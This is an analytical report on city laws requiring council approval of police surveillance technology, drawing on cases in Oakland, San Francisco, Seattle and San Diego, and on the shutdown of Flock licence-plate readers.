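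The contract also raises doubts about how long the Chinatown victory lasted. In 2021 the commission stopped a plan to share footage from cameras on private property with the police. Four and a half years later the council authorised the police to connect private cameras across the city. Flock Safety's *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025) lists Chinatown business owners and the Oakland branch of the NAACP among the supporters. The national NAACP had been a partner in the original campaign for approval laws. Flock has an interest in making its support look broad, but the vote did not simply divide residents from police.

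Oakland's decisions suggest that the council mostly followed its commission when it advised allowing a tool on conditions or banning something the police were not openly asking for. But when the commission wanted to take plate readers away, the council looked for a compromise in 2022 and overruled the commission in 2025.

### Do the cameras solve crimes?

Police argue that plate readers help find suspects and stolen cars and make up for a shortage of officers. At the December meeting, Lieutenant Gabriel Urquiza told the council that plate-reader data had led to 98 arrests since July 2024 and helped police recover 32 vehicles and 29 guns. He said deterrence was also a main purpose, and that homicides and carjackings in the city were dropping significantly. Oakland had 509 sworn officers at the time, while a study released by the council had recommended 877. Tuan Ngo, a Vietnamese immigrant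 who spoke in favour of the contract, said the cameras had caught many violent robbers and that no immigrant had been deported because of them. Council member Janani Ramachandran said she had been sceptical of Flock, "but we really need this".

Urquiza's figures come to about six arrests a month. They don't show whether the cameras raised the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that police solve, usually by arresting someone. Suppose a city has 100 carjackings a year and police solve 30. The city installs plate readers, and the next year they contribute to 20 carjacking arrests. If police would have made 15 of those arrests anyway, the cameras raised the number solved from 30 to 35. Crediting the cameras with all 20 arrests would make their effect look four times as large as it was.

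To estimate the cameras' effect, the city would need a comparison, such as one between similar districts with and without them. It would also need a comparison to attribute the drop in homicides and carjackings to the cameras, since crime can fall for many other reasons.

The 98 arrests are consistent with the commission's earlier finding that readers had been instrumental in only one case, because the two figures come from different periods and the commission applied a stricter test. A camera can contribute to an arrest without being instrumental in solving the crime, and an arrest does not always lead to a conviction.

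Seattle's council had even less evidence when it approved plate readers for patrol cars in 2021. Southerland found that the police had offered six undated examples of arrests for serious crimes, without saying whether anyone was convicted. The same system had scanned 37,000 plates in 24 hours. In Berkeley, the police justified GPS trackers by their effectiveness in "apprehending bike thieves" and gave no figures. The tools may still work, but councils were approving them without a measured benefit to weigh against the loss of privacy, even where the law required that comparison.

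### Cities that dropped plate readers without an approval law

Quite a few cities without approval laws have also turned cameras down, which suggests that these laws are not the main reason for refusals. Piedmont Exedra reports that the California cities of Richmond and Santa Cruz shut down their Flock cameras over concerns about data breaches, shortly before Oakland's vote. Mountain View, also in California, voted to end its contract after an audit found that federal agencies had been able to access its camera data without the police department's knowledge.

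Alameda, San Pablo and Culver City had earlier turned down plate-reader contracts with a company that shared data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal deportation agency, according to Ozer, then technology and civil liberties director at the ACLU of California. None of these six cities was on DeGroff and Cahn's 2021 list of places with a general law on surveillance technology.

Oakland, which has one of the strongest approval laws, kept its cameras. San Diego, which also has a law, approved a camera network and later shut it down. The comparison doesn't show that the laws make refusal less likely. The six cities are not a fair sample of those without a law, because the news covers cancellations but usually not quiet contract renewals. Oakland also has its own reasons for wanting cameras, such as its shortage of police.

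In the six cases, fears about deportation put political pressure on councils that had no approval law, and that pressure was enough to move them. The same fears could also explain refusals in cities that have such a law, which makes it harder to credit the law for those refusals. *Local Police Surveillance* had warned that local oversight would "only be as strong as communities are willing to make it".

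A law could still help by making a city deal with data sharing before it signs a contract. This may not always be enough, because an impact report can only include what its writers know. Police in Mountain View did not know that federal agencies could access their data until an audit of cameras already in use revealed it.

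## Did police follow the approved rules, and how were the laws weakened?

Police in San Francisco, Oakland and Seattle have broken rules that came with their cities' approval laws. Most of the known breaches are missing or late documents, but officers have also used tools that their city council had banned or never approved. San Francisco's record is the best documented because its 2019 law requires city auditors to check compliance.

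### San Francisco's missing policies and empty reports

In its October 2025 audit, the San Francisco Controller's Office tested two small samples. The auditors examined one technology at each of 11 departments, half of the 22 with an approved use policy, to see whether the departments had followed the approval procedure. They also examined one technology at each of 12 departments whose policies dated from 2021, to see whether the departments reported on their tools after approval. Both were convenience samples, not random ones, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of all departments complied. The samples also left out departments that had never obtained a policy, which might well have done worse.

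By August 2024 the city had 53 approved use policies, but 31 technologies that departments already used when the law passed still had none. The police owned 22 of the 31, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots. The law had required departments to propose policies for all their existing tools by 27 December 2019. The Committee on Information Technology, which guides departments through the process, gave them 90 more days but no formal extension after that. The Board of Supervisors, the city's council, adopted its first use policy in July 2021.

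The committee blamed the delay on the pandemic, its own lack of staff and the limited capacity of some departments. It had only one employee assigned to the law because it had received no extra money to run it. This explanation is plausible, since departments other than the police owned nine of the 31 technologies. But the police also had little reason to hurry, because they could keep using their old tools while they waited.

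Departments did better at filing their annual reports. All 12 in the sample filed on time, but some reports contained almost no evidence. The Fire Department wrote only that it had used its drones "according to policy". The homelessness department called its security camera effective but gave no data. The police reported the number of gunshot detection alerts but not how many were correct.

San Jose's equivalent report for 2023 classed 64% of alerts as real gunfire and 19% as false alarms. A council could use those figures to decide whether the system was worth its cost, as councils are supposed to do under approval laws. San Francisco's police met the deadline but gave supervisors only a count of alerts, which was not enough to make that decision.

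Police must also report to the supervisors within 60 days of using an unapproved tool in an emergency. The auditors found that police filed four of six such reports on time, one 8 days late and one 45 days late. Police said that one was late because staff took extra care with their first report, and the other because staff were unsure whether the law covered the incident. The auditors thought these reasons fair. But the city keeps no central record of emergency uses, so the auditors could count only the reports that departments had posted online and would have missed any use that a department did not disclose.

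Nobody in the city had the job of catching such omissions. Departments investigated complaints against themselves and disclosed the results in their own annual reports. If a department left out a complaint, neither the supervisors nor the public had a way of knowing.

Other technologies never enter the approval process. State law bars California cities from interfering with the investigations of the district attorney and the sheriff, so each office can exempt its tools by explaining in a letter how compliance would obstruct its work. The district attorney had exempted 26 technologies and the sheriff 22, together almost as many as the city's 53 approved policies. Both lists include face-recognition software, which the law forbids other departments to use. Police and probation officers need an approved policy to use a GPS tracker, but sheriff's deputies do not.

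### Oakland's plate readers

Oakland's police may have had a partly technical reason for not doing the required audits and reports on their licence-plate readers. In October 2022, the council passed a compromise that cut data retention from two years to six months and required quarterly reports. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Oakland action on license plate readers tries to balance violent crime worries* reports that the compromise also gave the police $16,000 to upgrade their software so they could produce the reports. If the police needed the upgrade, the city had let them use the readers for years without the software to follow its reporting rule.

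Oakland police began using a new plate-reader system in July 2024, and the dispute shifted to who else could search the data. A year later the San Francisco Standard, a news site, reported that they had given plate data to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It later revised this to say they had once fulfilled a request related to an ICE investigation. In its *OPD Response to San Francisco Standard Article*, the Oakland Police Department (2025) called both versions misleading and said that none of its members had been involved. It referred to its agreement to share data with other California agencies, so one of those agencies may have run the search. If so, the denial would be accurate, but Oakland's data would still have reached a federal investigation.

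In September 2021, Brian Hofer, then on Oakland's privacy commission, and Secure Justice, which he directs, sued the city for sharing license plate data unlawfully. The city settled in 2024 and promised to follow a revised police order on license plate readers. Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025) reports that Hofer and Secure Justice sued again in November 2025, alleging that the police had broken the new rules "from the first day", and asked the court to stop Oakland from using the readers.

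According to the second petition, audit logs show "millions of searches by external agencies", some of them federal or from other states. A California law, S.B. 34, prohibits sharing plate data with agencies outside the state. The number of searches may exaggerate agencies' interest in Oakland, because an officer who searches a supplier's shared network can query many cities' databases at once. But any sharing that the law prohibits would still be illegal even if the officer had no particular interest in Oakland.

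The petition also alleges that police told the council that only ShotSpotter could provide gunshot detection, even though they knew other companies sold similar systems. If that is true, the council lacked the facts it needed to compare alternatives, which Oakland's law requires it to do. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and there is no reported ruling on them.

### A detective's account in Seattle

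Seattle detectives had been using the face-recognition service Clearview AI since at least September 2019, according to the ACLU of Washington (2020). The service compares a photo with about three billion images the company has collected from the internet. The police never asked the city council for permission to use it, so the council never voted on it. Records that a member of the public requested in June 2020 revealed the use, which the city's own surveillance reporting had not disclosed.

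The city's police watchdog focused its investigation on one detective. PubliCola's *ACLU Calls on Durkan to Ban Facial Recognition Software* (2020) reported that the account's logins came from desktop computers in city buildings. The watchdog's director, Andrew Myerberg, said that opening an account might not break police policy, but using it for police work clearly would.

It was less clear whether the detective could have broken the surveillance ordinance. Mary Dory, an auditor working on the case for the city's inspector general, thought the ordinance applied to the department. If the department used an unapproved tool, the city could take the tool away. In PubliCola's *SPD Detective's Use of Prohibited Facial Recognition Software Raises Questions* (2020), she said the ordinance "isn't focused on individual officers who have gone rogue or made a mistake". This is a serious gap when one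 officer can start using a powerful tool by opening an account.

The Seattle Office of Police Accountability (2021), a watchdog, found that the detective had behaved unprofessionally, and he was suspended for one day without pay. The office did not sustain a second allegation and referred the matter to the department's management. The police training unit told the office that officers received no specific training on the ordinance, about four years after the council had passed it. The office recommended training and a policy listing which technologies officers could use. It also told the department either to prohibit face recognition or to ask the city to clarify the law.

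A department can therefore submit every tool it owns for approval while its officers use tools it doesn't own. An impact report written before a purchase can't show this, so someone would have to check what officers do on their computers.

### Getting the data without buying the tool

Police can often get a surveillance tool's information from someone else who owns the tool. San Francisco's law covers borrowing tools as well as buying them, but borrowing leaves no invoice and may take only a phone call.

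During the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd in 2020, San Francisco's police got live access to a business association's cameras around Union Square without asking the city's supervisors. The EFF, which represented three protesters together with the ACLU, says the police monitored more than 300 cameras for eight days. The trial judge's account, quoted by the appeal court, describes much more limited use, in which an officer checked a laptop several times to see whether crowds were forming in Union Square and found no activity. Both accounts could be true, since the police had access throughout and may have looked only occasionally.

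New Orleans police went much further. In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that they had received live face-recognition alerts for about two years from Project NOLA, a private non-profit that runs its own camera network. The software compared the faces of everyone who passed the cameras with a list of wanted people and sent matches to officers' phones. But a 2022 ordinance allowed police to use face recognition only to search for specific suspects in violent crimes, and required them to report those searches to the city council. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the alerts a month before the report.

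Project NOLA owned the cameras and the software, so the police did not have to buy them. A council that reviewed only police purchases would have had nothing to vote on. It could still forbid officers to act on alerts from such a system, but to enforce the ban it would need records of who received the alerts, and a private group might hold those records.

Police can get around a ban through another police force, as they can through a private group. San Francisco's law bans face recognition, although departments may buy devices capable of it if they leave the function off. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports that the city's police have admitted to getting around the ban six times by asking other forces to run searches, and blamed most of the cases on two officers. Secure Justice alleges in a lawsuit that there were more, and KALW (2024)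 reported that the group's evidence included officers' emails. According to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025), the lawsuit alleges that police in neighbouring Daly City and a regional intelligence centre ran the searches.

Data can also leave a city through a supplier's network. A San Francisco resident claimed in a federal lawsuit that police in Georgia and Texas had searched data from the city's nearly 500 Flock plate readers on behalf of ICE. He dropped the case in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *San Francisco Resident Drops Suit Over License Plate Readers* (2026), so no court ruled on the claim. Even if a council has approved the cameras, its vote protects residents only if the police set the sharing options as the policy requires and someone checks that they stay that way.

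Emergency exceptions seem to have mattered less than these other routes, at least in San Francisco, where the auditors found six reported uses. They are also easier to monitor, because police who openly use an exception have to write a report, while an officer who asks a friend in another force for a face search does not.

### How San Francisco loosened its law

Mayor London Breed first proposed a ballot measure to make large exceptions to San Francisco's law, but withdrew it after more than 30 local organisations objected, according to the EFF. In September 2022 the supervisors voted 7–4 to let police watch private cameras live during life-threatening situations, large events and criminal investigations. Axios' *What your supervisor thinks about police surveillance* (2022) gives the terms: police needed permission from the camera's owner and from an officer of at least captain's rank, could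 watch for up to 24 hours, and would lose the power after 15 months unless the supervisors renewed it. The approval law worked more or less as designed here, because the supervisors gave police what they wanted but set limits and an end date.

Under Breed's Proposition E, which voters passed in March 2024, police no longer need an approved policy for body-worn cameras, fixed cameras in public places or drones that chase vehicles. The chief of police can authorise the fixed cameras without anyone else's approval. Police may use face recognition on the drones' video, despite the city's general ban. They can also try any other new tool for a year without an approved policy, and can keep using it after that until the supervisors vote on one.

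Suppose the police start using a new tool in January 2025. They have until January 2026 to propose a policy. If the supervisors then take two years to decide, the tool will have been in use for three years before anyone outside the department approves it. By then the police will have trained officers on it and can probably point to some arrests. To reject it, the supervisors would have to take away a working tool, which is likely to be politically harder than declining to buy one. The backlog of older technologies suggests that a decision could take two years or more.

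The supervisors made further changes in December 2024. Departments now file one combined report every two years instead of a report on each technology every year. The amendments also dropped a requirement to send proposed policies to the city attorney and the mayor before the supervisors considered them.

Supporters of these changes had a reasonable complaint about paperwork. In San Francisco, each use policy is an ordinance, so the city attorney has to approve the draft, a committee reviews it, the full board votes twice and the mayor can veto it. The surveillance law added its own reviews and posting requirements. The auditors found that most departments in their sample had not followed all the extra steps, and that this did little harm because the normal process already made the documents public. An earlier audit had also called the law burdensome. According to the auditors, the exemptions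 in Proposition E were meant to free the police from some of this work so that they could use technology more effectively.

But the exempted tools are not the least risky ones. The police need no policy to fly a drone with face recognition over a car chase, while a device that counts people anonymously still requires one. The auditors thought the city might be wasting effort on harmless devices while exempting dangerous ones from any check.

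They recommended matching the level of scrutiny to the risk, as in San Jose. They also suggested that the city still require policies and reports for the police, sheriff and district attorney, but keep sensitive details secret. This would address the worry that criminals could learn from the documents how to avoid detection, but the public would have to rely more on officials to judge what is sensitive.

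The Board of Supervisors rejected the recommendation to amend the law in this way. It replied that the technology committee had "already adopted a risk-based approach in practice". It also said that the city treated all surveillance technologies as having risk, to be consistent across departments. The two statements are hard to reconcile, since a risk-based approach treats some technologies as less risky than others. The auditors marked the recommendation as contested and said they would reassess the matter in a future audit.

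The City Administrator accepted the other five recommendations, and in September 2025 formally named the technology committee as the body that issues standards under the law. Her office promised to decide by June 2026 whether the committee had enough staff, and the committee was to analyse other ways of running the oversight by then. The committee was due to publish rules for departments by July 2026 and guidance on what evidence belongs in annual reports by the end of September. It is unclear whether the city met any of these deadlines.

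In July 2026 the supervisors voted to have auditors check surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. The change was part of a 362-page ordinance to tidy up the city's codes. The city attorney's office had worked with a Stanford University lab that used AI to find redundant requirements, according to Mission Local (2026). Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected that frequent audits were "crucial to honoring civil liberties". The supervisors restored several other reports, including one on sexual harassment complaints, but kept the change to the surveillance audits. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a 7–4 vote on first reading, but city ordinances need a second vote before they become law.

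Lee Hepner, who helped write the 2019 law, told the San Francisco Public Press that after five years a department could lawfully have erased the relevant data, and the deadline for lawsuits could have passed. He seems right, though the annual audits had not been very timely either. The one published in October 2025 covered only policies approved before November 2023. A thorough audit every two years might be better than a late one every year, but a five-year gap is longer than the time between the 2019 law and Proposition E.

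The part of the law that covers the police has weakened most, although the police were the main reason for having it. Other departments still go through the approval process. In November 2026, the agenda of a San Francisco Board of Supervisors committee included amended plate-reader policies from the airport and the parks department.

### Has the right to sue produced compliance?

San Francisco's law lets residents sue if the city does not fix a violation within 30 days of written notice, and the city pays their lawyers if they win. The EFF argues that police would otherwise ignore the rules, because officials rarely have the resources to oversee other officials and often don't want to expose colleagues. It cites a California law that requires approval before police acquire military equipment but does not give residents a similar right to sue. The EFF says San Francisco's police knowingly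 ignored that law.

The surveillance law includes a right to sue, yet the police still left 22 technologies without policies, so the comparison supports the EFF less than it may seem. Lawsuits help only if they end in an order or agreement that the police follow, and most cases so far have not ended that way.

The Union Square protesters sued in October 2020, seeking a declaration that the police had broken the law and an order against using private cameras without approval. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. San Francisco*, the trial judge ruled for the city in February 2022. The ruling relied on the exception for tools that departments were already using when the law took effect in July 2019. The judge decided that the camera network qualified because the police had used it for a single event, the Pride celebration in June 2019.

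The protesters appealed, but while the case was pending, the supervisors approved police use of private cameras. The California Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal as moot in *Williams v. City of San Francisco* (2023), because the protesters had not asked for damages and the court could not order police to stop doing something that was now allowed. The court never decided whether the police had acted lawfully in 2020, and it let the city recover its costs on appeal.

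A council can therefore end a lawsuit by approving the conduct that prompted it. The protesters who sued still gained something, since the new policy imposed limits that had not existed before. The lawsuit may have pushed the police to seek approval, though they might have sought it anyway. But the protesters got no ruling that would stop police from relying on the same exception for another tool.

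Secure Justice used the notice procedure in June 2023, when it told San Francisco's police that they had missed the deadlines for their policies. It sued in July 2024. ID Tech Wire reports Secure Justice's claim that the police, who had identified 42 existing technologies by 2020, stopped submitting policies for them after July 2021. Hofer said that the police had "ignored every single right-to-cure letter". The auditors later counted 22 police technologies without policies. The police may have made some progress after the complaint, or the two counts may group technologies differently. Even if there was progress, policies were still missing more than two years after the letter, although the law gives a city 30 days to fix such a problem. The outcome of the lawsuit is unclear.

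Oakland's first case took about three years to settle, and the plaintiffs in the second allege that the city never complied with the settlement. A settlement can make a city's duties more precise, but someone has to keep checking that the city meets them. In Oakland, the same small group that brought the first case has done this.

The clearest success came in Marin County, north of San Francisco, through state prohibitions rather than an approval law. Residents sued the sheriff for letting hundreds of federal and out-of-state agencies search local plate-reader data. In a 2022 settlement, he agreed to stop, to comply with S.B. 34 and a state law that limits cooperation with immigration enforcement, according to the EFF. The county also paid $49,000 in legal fees, inewsource (2022) reported. Because state law prohibited the sharing, no county council could make the case moot by approving it.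 A rule that police must first obtain a vote is easier to satisfy late, by getting the vote afterward. But a clear prohibition is evidently not enough by itself, since Oakland's police face similar accusations under S.B. 34.

In September 2025 San Francisco supervisor Matt Dorsey introduced a bill that would make it much more expensive for residents to sue under the surveillance law. He says the law's awards of legal fees encourage "baseless but costly lawsuits" and have already cost taxpayers hundreds of thousands of dollars. The bill was still pending in July 2026. The city pays the other side's legal fees only if it loses, so a baseless suit should earn its lawyers nothing, though the city still has to pay for its own defence. Dorsey could fairly reply that the same money would have paid for someone to clear the backlog of policies, which would probably do more for compliance than another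 lawsuit. But the city had six years to hire that person and left the job to one employee.

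## Why did San Diego approve a camera network and later shut it down?

San Diego has shut down two networks of streetlight cameras, the first in 2020 and the second in November 2026. It adopted an approval law between the two, so we can compare how the city handled cameras before and after the law.

The first network began as an environmental project. About a decade ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, which its Sustainability Department had promoted as a source of data on traffic and parking. Police took well over a year to realise that 3,000 of the lights contained cameras. In 2018 they started using the footage to solve crimes, including a deadly shooting at a fast-food restaurant. The city had no law requiring approval, so police did not need a council vote to use the streetlights this way.

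Residents asked who could see the footage, and civil-rights groups and technology experts joined to oppose the system. By late summer 2020, the city had shut it down. The San Diego Union-Tribune told this history in an article that the Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans (PANA) reposted as *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). PANA works with immigrants and refugees and belongs to the coalition that fought the cameras.

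In June 2022, a grand jury found no valid privacy concerns in police use of the streetlights and urged the city to restore the network immediately, as Mayor Todd Gloria recalled in a column, *From the Mayor's Desk* (2023). Also in 2022, the council adopted its approval law, the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance, which gave a Privacy Advisory Board a role in reviewing police technology.

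### The second network

The police then asked for 500 new streetlight cameras combined with Flock's licence-plate readers. The council approved their use on 1 August 2023, although many of the activists who had fought the first network objected, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). In November, after nearly eight months of discussion, the council approved a five-year agreement with Ubicquia, which supplied the cameras. Flock also worked under this agreement. These were the first technologies authorised under the ordinance, according to the police department's *San Diego Police Get Final Approval to Deploy Smart Streetlight* (2023).

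Almost immediately, outside agencies began accessing the plate data without authorisation. They did so nearly 13,000 times between 29 December 2023 and 17 January 2024, Tamrat reports in the San Diego Voice & Viewpoint. That is about 650 times a day, though searches of a shared network may inflate the count, as in Oakland. Gloria later blamed a configuration error that had let in law enforcement agencies within California. The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026), a summary of press reports, lists Border Patrol and ICE among the agencies that gained access.

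Less than a week after that access ended, the council voted 6–2 to loosen the approval law. Axios (2024) reported that the majority said the law wasted time on uncontroversial tools such as key cards for city staff. This complaint was reasonable and much like the one San Francisco's auditors made. But the council members probably did not know about the outside searches. The police first told them in a June 2025 memo, after leaving the episode out of their annual report. The San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025) described the omission as a mistake and said that the department had stopped sharing data with federal and out-of-state agencies, on guidance from the state's justice department.

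### The privacy board asks for a halt

Under the ordinance, the privacy board considers each year whether a technology's benefits outweigh its costs, whether civil rights are protected, and whether its use should continue, change or stop. For the 2025 review, the council had decided in its budget that police could keep the readers only if the annual report won approval at several public meetings, according to Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review of Highly Effective License Plate Reader*. The first was the privacy board's meeting on 5 November.

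The board had drafted a memo recommending approval if the police made certain changes. At the meeting, after "significant discussion and amendments", it voted unanimously to recommend that the council stop using the readers until the police had made the changes (minutes of the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, 2026). The board's final memo, *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), said that neither Flock nor the police were complying with the ordinance.

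The board's demands were fairly modest. It wanted Flock to attest in writing that nobody had accessed the data beyond what the police had already reported. It also wanted a qualified person to read Flock's security audits, since nobody in the city seemed to be doing so and the audit report Flock had supplied did not cover privacy. Finally, it wanted the police to answer residents' complaints in their annual report and write down which duties were theirs and which belonged to the city's IT department.

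Flock kept the data on Amazon's servers, and the board said the city had no practical, independent way to confirm who had accessed it there. Access logs probably covered only the police department's own part of the system. Flock was therefore asked for a written statement. A signed statement would have given the city grounds to hold Flock responsible for a false answer, but it would not have let anyone check the answer.

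A week later the council's Public Safety Committee backed all 54 police technologies under review. It voted unanimously to ignore the board's recommendation, according to *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025), a report by the local public broadcaster KPBS. The mayor's office had listed the board's meeting as one where the annual report needed approval, but in practice the board could not block anything.

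The full council met for nearly six hours on 9 December 2025. Hundreds of people spoke, most of them against the plate readers. The council approved 52 of the 54 policies unanimously, but split 6–2 on the streetlight cameras and 5–3 on the plate readers. Council member Raul Campillo called giving up the plate readers "short-sighted" and said San Diego had one of the strongest policies on their use.

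Some council members were already looking for another supplier. The next day, in *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia* (2025), the council's president, Joe LaCava, and his deputy, Kent Lee, asked the police to find out what other companies could offer. The city had signed the original contract without competing bids.

### Why the council changed its mind

The council voted again around June 2026 to continue the contract. In September, the local American Civil Liberties Union foundation sued the city and its police over the readers.

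On 13 October council member Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the readers several times, called for removing them. He said that immigrant families were afraid of being separated and that many people worried the cameras were helping the Trump administration's crackdown. His switch gave opponents a majority (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*). On 21 October the council's budget committee voted unanimously to advance a proposal to end the contract. Gloria could still veto it. He said that month that limiting the readers would make life easier for criminals.

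A news report on 12 November removed that obstacle. *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* (McWhinney, 2026) revealed that police had used the readers to investigate one of their own officers, whom they suspected of a sexual relationship with a woman he had met on a domestic violence call. In August 2025, internal affairs investigators had the data searched for his personal car and for hers. This was an official use of the system, and the department said its policy allowed it. Internal affairs had used the readers in six misconduct investigations.

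The searches helped little. According to The Dispute Index, they did not show the two cars near each other, and investigators later used the patrol car's own location data to place the officer's car at the woman's home. The police union demanded that the city stop using Flock for administrative investigations and later told its members that the city had agreed.

Campillo withdrew his support the day the story appeared. He called for an immediate suspension and an audit, and said his backing had "never been unconditional". This gave opponents six of the nine votes, enough to override a veto. On 13 November Gloria said he would not use his veto. He said "safeguards alone are not enough" because Flock and the city's use of the technology had lost public trust.

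The annual review was due in December, but LaCava brought it forward to 16 November. The council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to withdraw its authorisation for the readers. At least four of the seven had not voted against the readers the previous December. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a reposted KPBS report, called the result a "stunning turnaround". The council voted separately, 5–2, to end the streetlight cameras, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026).

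| Date | Who voted | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2023 | Council | Let police use the new cameras and plate readers | Approved, on a split vote |
| 14 November 2023 | Council | Approve the contract | Approved |
| 5 November 2025 | Privacy board | Halt the readers until police make changes | Unanimously in favour |
| 12 November 2025 | Public Safety Committee | Reauthorise 54 technologies | 4–0 in favour |
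| 9 December 2025 | Council | Keep the readers | 5–3 in favour |
| About June 2026 | Council | Continue the contract | Majority in favour |
| 21 October 2026 | Budget committee | Advance a proposal to end the contract | Unanimously in favour |
| 16 November 2026 | Council | End the readers' authorisation | 7–0 in favour |

By noon the next day, every police officer except two administrators winding down the system had lost access. Flock said on 20 November that it had disconnected its services. The city kept plate data that police had already saved as evidence and was working with Flock to delete the rest. Ubicquia agreed to remove the cameras at no cost to the city. *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* (Ludy, 2026) gives 1 February as the deadline. The city can't retrieve whatever outside agencies learned from their searches in the first weeks.

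### What the police lost

The police had a fairly strong case for the readers. By December 2025, they said the system had assisted more than 600 investigations, led to more than 420 arrests, and helped recover at least 20 guns and $5.8 million in stolen property, including 440 vehicles. KPBS reported that every council member accepted that the readers worked, including those who wanted them removed. Sean Elo-Rivera, who voted no, objected that a system "watching everyone, all the time" was bound to be effective.

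The privacy board found these figures hard to interpret. The police had reported that the readers helped with 11 homicides, and the board asked how many homicides the city had in a year. *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?* (Figueroa, 2025) puts the number at 36 in 2024. If the two figures cover the same period, the readers assisted in nearly a third of homicide cases. That is much more impressive than the figure of 600 investigations, which was given without a total to compare it with, though the readers' assistance did not necessarily solve the cases.

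The police also said that vehicle theft fell by 20% between 2023 and 2024. This is weaker evidence, because most of the cameras seem not to have been in place for the first half of 2024. In December 2025, a council member who supported the technology said the city had had it for only a year and a half. The board wanted historical data on how many cases police opened and closed, which would have allowed at least a rough comparison.

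The network cost about $3.5 million to install, and the agreement cost $2 million a year, according to KOGO News' *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras* (2026). Those costs barely changed between the council's votes in 2025 and 2026, and there is no sign that the license plate readers became less useful, but council members came to have less trust in the people who could search the data.

### Would it have happened without the law?

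The annual review put the readers on the council's agenda, but the council could probably have held much the same vote a few weeks later without it. By mid-October, opponents already had a majority, and the budget committee had sent the full council a proposal to end the contract. The review alone also doesn't explain the shutdown, since it had led to a vote to keep the readers eleven months earlier. It did let the council withdraw permission midway through a five-year contract that would otherwise have run until late 2028. Without the review, ending the contract early might have been harder, because the authorisation let the council stop police use whatever the contract said.

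The law's disclosures also helped opponents, though less than one might expect. The annual report listed the agencies that had received data and, after a correction, described the unauthorised access. The privacy board officially found that the police were breaking the law. All of this was available in December 2025, when the council still voted to keep the readers.

Internal affairs records and a local news site revealed the searches that won over Campillo and the mayor. The searches took place in August 2025, before the council's review that year. Gloria assured residents at the time that staff logged and reviewed every search. Such a review was unlikely to flag the internal affairs searches, because the department thought they were allowed. Auditors who judge police conduct by the department's own reading of a policy will miss uses that the department permits but the public finds shocking.

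National politics explains more of the change. Whitburn, whose vote created a majority, gave fear of immigration enforcement as his reason. KPBS counted 20 places around the country that voted to disable, reject or end Flock's technology during 2025, and some Californian cities without approval laws did the same. But Donald Trump had already been president for nearly eleven months when San Diego's council voted 5–3 to keep the readers, and Oakland's council approved its own Flock contract a week later. Fear of federal agencies therefore had to grow, or be supported by better evidence, before it changed the result.

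San Diego's first camera network is the best reason to doubt that the approval law was necessary. The city shut that network down about two years after police started using it, without an approval law. The second network lasted slightly longer after its cameras were installed. The two cases differ in too many ways to blame the law for the delay, but it evidently did not make the shutdown faster.

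The law seems to have made more difference at the start. Police began using the first network without asking the council, but for the second they needed months of public meetings and a written policy. Under that policy they could keep plate data for only 30 days, compared with a year at the county sheriff's office and two years in nearby Escondido. Two other local cities also settled on 30 days, so San Diego might have chosen a short period even without the law. Still, deleting the data early protects people from any later search of it, including searches that nobody would discover.

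Most likely, fear of immigration enforcement produced a majority against the cameras, and the internal affairs story made that majority large enough to survive a veto. The law probably gave it a convenient way to act. The law may also have influenced how supporters defended the cameras. Campillo and Gloria had cited San Diego's safeguards as a reason to keep the readers. Once those safeguards looked inadequate, the two could change sides without saying that the technology was useless.

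### Review votes or a single approval?

The council that approved the cameras in 2023 could not have known that outside agencies would search the data within weeks, that the next federal government would greatly expand immigration enforcement, or that internal affairs would use the readers to follow a victim's car. An impact report might have raised some of these possibilities, but supporters could have dismissed them as speculation. By 2026 the council had three years of evidence. If the city had required only one approval, the council would have made its decision when it knew least about how the system would work.

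Review votes also make it easier for a council to approve a tool, because the decision is less risky if the council can reverse it the next year. This could help the police too, since a nervous council might otherwise refuse a useful tool.

A review can become a formality. In December 2025 the council reviewed 54 technologies in one evening, and the two most controversial got most of the attention. The members probably didn't weigh the costs and benefits of the other 52 with much care. Grading tools by risk, as San Jose does, would let a council review lower-risk ones less often.

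Councils may also react to scandal instead of evidence. The internal affairs searches were a small part of the readers' use, and the city could have banned those searches, as the police union wanted, while keeping a tool that had apparently helped in many homicide investigations. Campillo had asked for a suspension and an audit, which would have left this option open. On this view, San Diego's police lost a useful system because of a news story that broke four days before the vote.

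That is partly true, but a narrower rule would not have settled residents' larger worry that federal agents would get the data. The city's own privacy board had said it could not verify who was looking at the data. It is reasonable for elected representatives to decide whether to accept a risk that nobody can measure, even if they are under pressure when they do it.

As with first approvals, much depends on what happens if the council does nothing. San Diego's council had made continued use of the readers depend on approval in 2025, so supporters needed a majority every time the question came up. They won one in December 2025 and again the following summer, but by November 2026 they had no votes.

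## Did advisory citizen panels abroad change technology policy?

San Diego's council committee could ignore the city's privacy board because the board only gave advice. Most of the citizen panels that European governments and parliaments have set up to consider new technologies also only gave advice. The best known are the Danish consensus conferences. Danish policy sometimes moved in the direction a panel wanted, but it is hard to show that parliament would have decided differently without the panel.

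### How a Danish consensus conference worked

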